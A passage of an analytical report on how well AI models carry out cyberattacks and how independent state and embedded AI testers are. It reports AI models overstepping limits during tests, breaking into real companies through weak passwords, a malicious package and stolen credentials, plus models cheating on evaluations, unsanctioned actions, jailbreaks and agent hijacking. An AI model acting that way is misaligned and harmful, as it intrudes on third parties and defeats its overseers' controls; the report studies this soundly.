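| Somebody has the motive and means | Leave it out |

The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of these conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying averages across all organisations instead can greatly underestimate it, because an organisation that is easy to enter is often poorly defended inside as well. Suppose a tenth of organisations are badly run, and an attacker must get in, then be able to take over the network, then do so before anyone responds. Against a badly run organisation the attacker has a 50% chance at each step,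 and against any other the attacker has no chance at all. The average for each condition is then 5%, and multiplying the three gives 0.0125%. The true success rate is 1.25%, a hundred times higher, and an attacker who can pick out the badly run organisations will succeed one time in eight.

### Tests on systems nobody built as a range

AISI also tried models on a staging copy of its own cloud research platform, in a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy held no real data but had the same weaknesses as the live version. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or credentials. One model found a five-step route to other users' work for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the underlying flaw and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

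This is useful evidence because nobody planted the flaw and Zero Energy has no cloud services. The platform's owners also know more than most about this kind of attack. But the model had an insider's access from the start, and AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the exercise doesn't give a success rate.

Other evidence came from accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises run by Irregular. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

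- **Opus 4.7** failed to get into its simulated target, found a real company with the same name and entered it through weak passwords and services that required no login. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. One belonged to a security company that automatically examines new packages. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
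- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, according to ITWeb's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

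These cases show that models can break into production systems, sometimes with only basic techniques. For Opus 4.7, the real company was easier to break into than the simulated one, so a range can be harder than a real target even though ranges usually lack defenders.

The cases can't be turned into a success rate, because Anthropic hasn't published how many real systems its models tried and failed to enter. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* counts six with unauthorised access to an outside organisation, or about one in 23,500. But the models had simulated targets and had been told they were offline, so most runs presumably involved no attempt on a real organisation. The count of six is also incomplete, because the review missed the transcripts that contained the fourth case.

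The victims weren't a random sample either. One happened to share a name with a fictional company, and another routinely ran untrusted software. The third was one of thousands of systems the model had scanned, and the model may have chosen it because it looked weak. A criminal can select targets in the same way, so these cases may be a fair guide to what an opportunistic attacker could do, but they are a much weaker guide to the danger any particular company faces.

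### Getting into the network

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. AISI's ranges mostly omit this first stage of an attack.

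A British government trial gives some evidence about public-facing software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations used models to scan the government's public code for a month. They reported 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. One flaw could have let an outsider run code on an automated system that supported a key government service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

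An attacker could scan the same public code just as cheaply, but the trial didn't test whether a model could use what it found to enter a network. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and had other protections. The models also produced findings faster than people on the teams could check them. AISI had the same problem when it asked models to review its platform's source code. That method took little effort to set up but used the most human time, because many supposedly serious flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. An attacker would also have to sort through these false leads.

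*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on web applications directly. Its public benchmark, built by researchers at Fudan University in China, has two parts. In one, models look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the other, they start from an entry point and try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models in both parts.

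| GPT-5.5's task | Average over three attempts | Solved at least once in three | Average with the most detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Spread through networks | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The 31.7% measures partial progress through eight networks, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 completed attacks in 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The best models took over nearly everything on some of the eight networks but never got past the entry point on others. Testing on a single range can't show this variation.

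The models did worst on flaws deep inside a web application. GPT-5.5 found 35% of those that took two interactions to reach, such as logging in and opening a page, but only 11% of those that took six. Over three attempts, it found 31 different flaws in total. It found 17 of them at least twice, and its average score implies that it found only 5 every time. An attacker who can try repeatedly will therefore find many flaws that a single attempt would miss.

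The benchmark probably underestimates GPT-5.5 in other ways. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, while AISI's successful runs on Zero Energy typically took many hours. The main score also left out valid flaws that weren't on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media. But the benchmark doesn't cover phishing, Windows domains or cloud accounts, so it can't measure how well a model would attack a company where those are the main routes in.

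### Active defenders

Some of the Fudan networks had antivirus software, decoy services or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, the models could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues concluded that models can adapt to simple blocking but are still poor at stealth.

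AISI's cloud exercise had similar results. The exercise's detection systems matched those on the live platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to use other credentials. A company with only the basic product might have seen nothing. AISI doesn't report whether anyone could have acted on the more advanced system's warnings in time.

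Anthropic's accidental intrusions suggest that real defenders miss some attacks too. The company found the cases by searching its own records, up to seven months after they happened. If the victims noticed at the time, they apparently didn't trace the intrusions to Anthropic. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they reached parts of the production infrastructure before the intrusion was detected and contained.

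In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put AI attackers and AI defenders on the same networks. Opus 4.6 attacked in all 20 experiments. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack, and could then block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacker succeeded in all ten experiments on a simulated company network. In eight of them, it took over the defender's management software and used it to control machines. In the ten experiments on a simulated military network, the defender either won or forced a stalemate.

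The military result may have little to do with the defender. In earlier tests, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over an undefended military network, compared with about 4 hours for a company network. In the new experiments, the attacker had only about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and kept repeating their scans. That may be right, but every new experiment included a defender, so there is no undefended run for comparison. The company result is more informative because it shows that an active AI defender with a head start can still lose every time. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplied one of the two defending models, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make the defenders look weak.

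In the group's earlier work, AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55%. The reduction varied too much for anyone to correct a score from an undefended range by subtracting a standard amount. Human defenders may also do better or worse than AI ones.

Whether a security team stops an attack depends partly on how long the attack takes. Suppose defenders need 24 hours on average to notice an intruder and shut it out, and are equally likely to do so in each hour until they succeed. The probability that an attack needing *T* hours finishes first is then *e*^(−*T*/24). At their median times on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra would finish first in about 17% of attacks and GPT-6.2 Astra in about 53%, roughly three times as often. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run would finish first about 80% of the time.

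Defenders can use AI to respond faster too, but they face constraints that attackers don't. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacles are mainly organisational. An automated defender that disconnects the wrong system can stop a company from working, so managers are reluctant to let it act alone. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as advising a person. That is sensible for most businesses, but it leaves a delay while the person decides what to do, which an autonomous attacker doesn't have.

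### Models, money and motives

AISI tests models without safeguards, so its results matter most where attackers can get models without them, as they already can in some cases. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if people set up the task properly. Safeguards on the best closed models therefore give limited protection against attackers who only need to find ordinary flaws.

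The safeguards on OpenAI's models may give more protection against an attack like the one on Zero Energy, because no open-weight model is known to have completed it. An attacker would have to defeat those safeguards or wait until an open-weight model can complete such an attack.

Cost is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. If an attacker could run the model at that price and took over only one real organisation in 100 tries, the computing would cost about $16,800 per victim. That figure leaves out the cost of gaining initial access and getting around safeguards, but it is small compared with what many criminals could hope to gain.

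Governments have other motives. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states. These figures cover attacks with or without AI. They show that capable attackers already want to enter such systems, so some would use a cheaper method.

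### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers were using automated frameworks that security testers had built to check their own organisations' defences. The most prominent, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October attack on the European Commission. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the incidents the NCSC recorded included intrusions and disruption to organisations' operations.

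The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC said they exploited nothing new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the main weaknesses as default or leaked passwords, poorly protected interfaces between programs, and configuration mistakes. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems that lacked security fixes, but the attackers it described in November often didn't need known software flaws.

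This looks much more like Anthropic's accidental intrusions than the attacks on Zero Energy, where models investigated hardened services and built their own tools. Attackers probably have little reason to use harder methods while so many organisations leave easier openings. Some may also lack access to the strongest models. The record so far doesn't show whether a model that can take over a hardened range could do the same to a hardened company, because few attackers seem to have tried.

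The NCSC also mostly learns about attacks that somebody has noticed, so quiet attacks are less likely to appear in its records. It described the new tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Its November post, as reported, gives no figure for the increase, and its annual statistics end in August, just before the rise began. Infosecurity Magazine cites a count of 8,105 machines running such frameworks, but legitimate testers use them too, so that isn't a count of attackers.

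The NCSC said good security practice could stop nearly everything it had seen. It recommends reducing internet exposure, limiting how many requests an account can make, and setting tripwires, such as fake credentials in places where no legitimate user would look. Tripwires give early warning and waste the intruder's time. The Fudan results support using them, since the models there kept setting off decoys. But the NCSC's claim covers only this autumn's attacks, and models still got into Zero Energy, whose builders had followed much better security practice than the victims of those attacks.

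### When a range score is too low

A range score overstates how well a model would do against a well-monitored organisation because the range lacks active defenders, but limits on budget and elicitation can make the score too low. An attacker can spend months improving a scaffold, though a custom scaffold doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tried an agent designed for security testing on attacks that no model had completed, and it failed too because it didn't search the machines it had captured thoroughly enough to find the next step.

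An attacker can also spread attempts over many organisations. A model that succeeds against 2% of them is a small danger to any single company, but an attacker who tries 500 can expect about ten successes. A range score describes the chance of success against one network, so it doesn't measure the total number of victims.

In a real attack, a person can also help the model, which AISI's ranges deliberately exclude. A model that has a 10% chance of getting permanently stuck at each step would finish a 32-step attack alone only about 3% of the time, but about 96% of the time if a person could get it moving again up to six times. This assumes the person always knows what to do, which is too optimistic, but it shows how a model with a low range score could still be very useful to an expert.

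TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* relays Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work and people intervened fewer than seven times at critical points. A test that allowed no human help would not have measured this way of working. Anthropic expects that the main difference between more and less dangerous users will become the software they build around a model, because it lets them link the stages of an attack without a person.

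How much a model adds to an attack depends on what the person using it could have done alone, so even a perfect measure of what the two can do together wouldn't show it. With a model's help, an expert's success rate might rise from 60% to 70%, and a beginner's from almost nothing to 20%. The expert would still be more dangerous, but the model would have helped the beginner more, and there are many more beginners. AISI's range scores can't show this effect, but the institute could measure it by randomly assigning people with different levels of experience to attack a range with or without a model.

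## How independent state testing is

AISI and CAISI don't sell AI models, so they have no product of their own to promote. But a tester that takes no money from a company may still need its permission to access a model, and even a tester that needs nothing from companies may take instructions from a minister. It is more useful to ask separately who funds the tester, who controls its access, who chooses the model version and settings, who builds the test, who sees the draft, who decides whether to publish, and who the tester answers to.

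The table applies these questions to five kinds of tester. A commissioned private tester is a firm that a developer brings in, as OpenAI seems to have done with Irregular for GPT-6 Astra. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026.

| | AISI | CAISI | Commissioned private tester | Embedded evaluator | Developer |
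|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | British government | US government | Usually the developer | METR has its own funders | Developer |
| Who controls access? | Developer, and at times the US government | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who picks the version and settings? | Developer supplies the version, AISI sets scaffold and budget | Developer supplies the version, CAISI sets up the test | Tester and developer agree them | Evaluator, within the agreed access | Developer |
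| Who builds the test? | AISI and contractors | CAISI and academics | Tester | Evaluator | Developer and academics |
| Who sees the draft? | Unclear | Unclear | Developer, if it must approve publication | Developer, to request redactions | Developer |
| Who decides on publication? | AISI, within government limits | CAISI and the Commerce Department | Depends on the contract | Evaluator, subject to redactions | Developer |
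| To whom does the tester answer? | Ministers | Commerce secretary | Owners and clients | Its board and funders | Its board and shareholders |

The institutes are most independent of developers in funding and test design, and least independent in access to models. Access is not a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. AISI and CAISI are therefore most independent of the developer when they test Chinese open-weight models, and depend on the developer much more when they test closed American ones. The American government also has the strongest interest in the results of the tests on Chinese models.

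### What the access agreements cover

Companies give the institutes access voluntarily. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements are meant to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of "the state of international AI competition". They also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

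Two of those aims go beyond safety. Helping companies improve their products makes CAISI partly a consultant to the firms it tests, and tracking international competition gives it a reason to care who is ahead. The announcement gives no terms for confidentiality, company review of drafts or publication, so it is unclear whether a company could delay an unwelcome report. Some findings from classified tests will probably never become public.

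The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link later redirected to CAISI's site. The removal hid little because NIST kept its copy, but it was odd given that the agreement was meant to build trust in testing.

In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

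The British government won't routinely say which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused to give a "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, but said AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

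This secrecy makes it hard to interpret AISI's silence about a model. Suppose a fifth of an institute's tests produce results that embarrass a company, and the institute publishes 40% of those results and 90% of the rest. Embarrassing results would then make up 60% of the unpublished ones (0.12/0.20). A missing report would therefore give readers good reason to worry, but only if they knew the institute had tested the model. AISI could largely solve this by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even without the results.

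Developers fill part of the gap in their own documents, but they choose what to include. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It also said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch. Access to both is valuable because a tester who sees only an early checkpoint can't tell whether the final model is more dangerous.

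Testers can choose their own methods even when a company controls their access to the model. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which the labs apply their own methods. This independence is worth less if the labs can't publish their findings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six employees have office space, company hardware and internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

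METR can also describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is an important protection because a company could otherwise weaken a report through redactions without anyone noticing. If the evaluator can object openly, the company risks public criticism.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. An evaluator's tier therefore matters when interpreting reports of outside testing, because Anthropic could block a bad result from the lowest tier.

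Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable for access, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR is unlikely to need Anthropic's money, since it said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that METR accepted free computing credits from AI companies in its early years.

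OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** investigates whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** does two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
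- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** analyses what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's announcement that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has said it can also ask Apollo to delay publication.

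The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that OpenAI had skipped a safety check and no document proved it, Apollo would need the company's confirmation to report the claim. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but readers might not learn what.

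OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics said these terms fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

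Von Arx's criticism is fair, because an outsider would look to conversations between colleagues for doubts that never reached a formal report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The article's conclusion is too sweeping, since Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and complain about redactions, but OpenAI does have much more control over Apollo than Anthropic has over METR.

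Testers also need enough time and people to make use of their access. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who reviewed OpenAI's July incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. An embedded team of six could easily have the same problem.

Embedded evaluators don't replace state testers. The four evaluators at OpenAI are mostly studying alignment and safeguards, not how far a model can carry a cyberattack. A state institute can run models from several companies on the same range and use secret information about real attackers. But an embedded team can see how a company trained a model and how the model behaved in internal use, which AISI usually can't learn from a few days with a checkpoint.

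### Whether dependence on access softens the findings

An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to offend the company. The British government acknowledges that its position is weak. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that Britain had a "very tenuous ability" to get models for evaluation, and agreed that it couldn't stop a company from releasing one, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

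Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found some developers hadn't given the institute access for testing before release, contrary to an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. Even companies that cooperate can leave too little time for testing. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more details.

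Narayan defends the voluntary system by arguing that it works. In July, AISI had pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Narayan said no other country outside the United States had. Narayan attributed this access to the institute's technical skill and said that, as far as the government knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access through legislation.

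Developers cooperating voluntarily have also given the institutes early checkpoints, versions without safeguards and, in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's full reasoning. A company acting only under legal compulsion might supply the public version with its filters on, as late as the law allowed. But a good law could specify the version, the settings and the time allowed for testing, so the objection is weaker against a precise legal duty than a vague one.

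AISI has published many findings that embarrass the leading companies, which one would not expect if its dependence on access made it timid. Its July study found that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for creating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September it published its unfavourable comparison of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier models.

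The timing of two publications is also good evidence that AISI is independent of the companies, since an institute eager to please them would probably have delayed both. AISI released the GPT-6 Astra comparison on 28 September, when its access to new American models was in doubt. It published its critical investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, less than two weeks after the government announced that access had been restored.

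In early August AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had been responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in its July incident. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, which the Financial Times called a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That makes American policy or caution a much more likely reason than retaliation against AISI. Because the arrangement was voluntary, Anthropic didn't have to give a reason, and AISI had no right to the model.

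CAISI's record is harder to judge. Its best example of a finding against an American company is its discovery in July 2025 of two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but its experts then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

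This was skilled and useful work, but OpenAI published it as an example of successful cooperation. Finding a flaw that a company can repair serves the company as well as the public. Finding that a product is unsafe to sell would be a harder test of independence. CAISI has done dozens of evaluations, but its most detailed recent public reports are on Chinese models. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the institutes didn't name the American models they used for comparison.

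AISI has therefore shown that it will publish findings its hosts dislike. There is too little public evidence about CAISI to tell whether it is independent or timid. We can't tell from either record what the institutes left out. Both usually describe what a model can do and leave the release decision to the developer, which is easier for a company to accept than advice to cancel a launch.

### Ministers, security agencies and growth

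AISI is part of the government, so ministers can change its remit without a new law. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it and narrowed its work to security and crime. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the Home Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the NCSC among AISI's partners.

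These partners make the tests better. AISI couldn't easily have built a credible hardened network without people who defend real ones, and intelligence officers know which methods attackers are using. But a security agency might also keep a model's new attack method secret, either to give defenders time to prepare or because the agency could use the method itself. Outsiders usually couldn't tell which reason applied.

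The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In the same announcement, the department said it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The department was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with economic growth while its own institute tested the company's models. The government has since abolished the department, but the conflict of interest remains because the minister for AI is responsible for both AI growth and AI security.

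These interests could bias a result in either direction. A minister hoping for investment might prefer reassuring findings, while an institute that wants a larger budget benefits from alarming ones. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government planned to invest an additional £120 million in AISI, after months of concern about AI hacking. AISI publishes costs, attempts and the flaws in its range, which gives outsiders some protection against exaggeration because they can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

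Parliament is supposed to provide another check, but one of its committees has had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI was dealing with a serious incident during those months, which may explain the delay. But an institute without its own statute particularly needs parliamentary scrutiny, because otherwise it answers only to the ministers who fund it.

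### American interests and Britain's reliance on American models

In the United States, the commerce secretary directs CAISI, promotes the American AI industry and controls exports. As secretary, Howard Lutnick set CAISI's current remit and publicly celebrated its findings on Chinese models. On 12 June 2026, he used his export powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because it couldn't easily comply any other way.

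RUSI reports that the order followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. It isn't clear whether CAISI's tests played any part. But companies now have reason to fear that a finding of dangerous hacking ability could lead the same department to restrict their sales. That may make them less willing to give CAISI their strongest models for voluntary testing, or to help bring out the models' full ability. This would be less of a problem for an institute that answered to someone other than the official in charge of export controls.

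The wider American rules are also partly secret. In September, groups from the left and right asked the Trump administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government does with test results or which results would lead it to intervene.

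CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models are less worrying than this political setting suggests, because other testers can download the Chinese models and repeat much of the work. AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 broadly agreed with CAISI's. The bigger risk is selective testing and publication. A centre can report every score correctly and still mislead people if it publishes mostly the comparisons its own country wins.

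For AISI, the more immediate problem is that American officials can cut off its supply of models. Around 22 September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. ITPro quotes a senior American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had received GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so if the policy was already in place, officials either hadn't always enforced it strictly or had finished their own reviews quickly.

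Narayan announced on 12 October that Britain had regained access to the most powerful models before release. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan expressed confidence in the outcome but acknowledged that nobody relying on "someone else's technology" could assume it was permanent. AISI was using this access by November, at least with OpenAI, when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

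If American officials review a model first and the release date doesn't move, AISI gets fewer days for elicitation and repeated attempts. Even a short delay can therefore affect its results, which would tend to underestimate the model. If the model then scored lower than another, readers couldn't easily tell whether the cause was less testing time or a real difference between the models.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that even allied countries can lose access to American models within days. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and using more open-weight models as a hedge. Guarantees would help AISI, though an American administration could break them. Testing open-weight models is a poor substitute, because AISI needs to learn what the strongest models can do, and most of those are closed.

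### Shared contractors and staff

A few companies build tests for both AI developers and government agencies. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises ranges to both and calls the company's proving ground neutral. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it worked with AISI on the study of token budgets. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests let a Meta model reach an outside service.

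When AISI shares a contractor with developers, its tests may become too familiar to their models. This is a more practical danger than favouritism towards commercial clients, which sharing a contractor doesn't imply. SpecterOps, which helped build AISI's ranges, bases its scenarios on attacks from its own work, so a developer that buys its ranges could train a model on attacks similar to those in AISI's. The model would do better on AISI's range than on an equally difficult network built by someone else. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but AISI could guard against it by asking its contractors which developers have bought related scenarios, and by commissioning some ranges from builders that have no developers as clients.

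If one company configures the networks for several testers, a single error can cause similar incidents or inflate scores at all of them, so agreement between those testers is weaker evidence than it seems.

People also move between these organisations. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's roughly 100 employees as coming from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the institute said in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. It would be hard to test advanced models without hiring people who have worked on them, but staff might test a former employer, or a company they hope to join, less strictly. A rule keeping employees off tests of companies where they recently worked or are applying for jobs would reduce this risk with few drawbacks, although in a team of 100 it could sometimes exclude the most knowledgeable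 person.

The best-documented recent conflicts of interest involve senior figures outside AISI. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government research funder ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in September 2026. He initially kept the government post but resigned within days. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked the government what checks for such conflicts it had made before approving the arrangement.

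Rishi Sunak created AISI as prime minister and says companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". He is now a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* warned that his government had introduced policies that could be seen as benefiting such a company. Neither shows that Anthropic influenced an AISI test, but both make it easier to doubt a favourable finding about the company, and AISI can't remove that doubt by testing carefully.

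### Legal powers to test

By mid-October 2026 the British government had not introduced a bill to give AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, a minister replied that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the government was less opposed. ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reports that Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if that became a better way to protect the public.

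The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wants a separate regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's argument that AISI has excellent technical skills but no connection to anyone with the power to act on its findings. With a separate regulator, AISI could keep working closely with companies while another body made the decisions they disliked, though companies might still be less open if they knew that AISI would pass on its results.

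Members of the House of Lords have tried a quicker route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting important services. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* describes three amendments Lord Tarassenko proposed on statutory powers for AISI. In the Commons, Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but it was unlikely to progress without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

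In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the proposed duty to report serious incidents might have applied only to the operators of essential services that AI had harmed.

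A British law would help AISI much more against a reluctant company than against a reluctant American government. Parliament could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, though the company might respond by launching there later or not at all. But if the American government banned the export of the model, as it did in June, the company couldn't obey a British order to hand it over without breaking American law.

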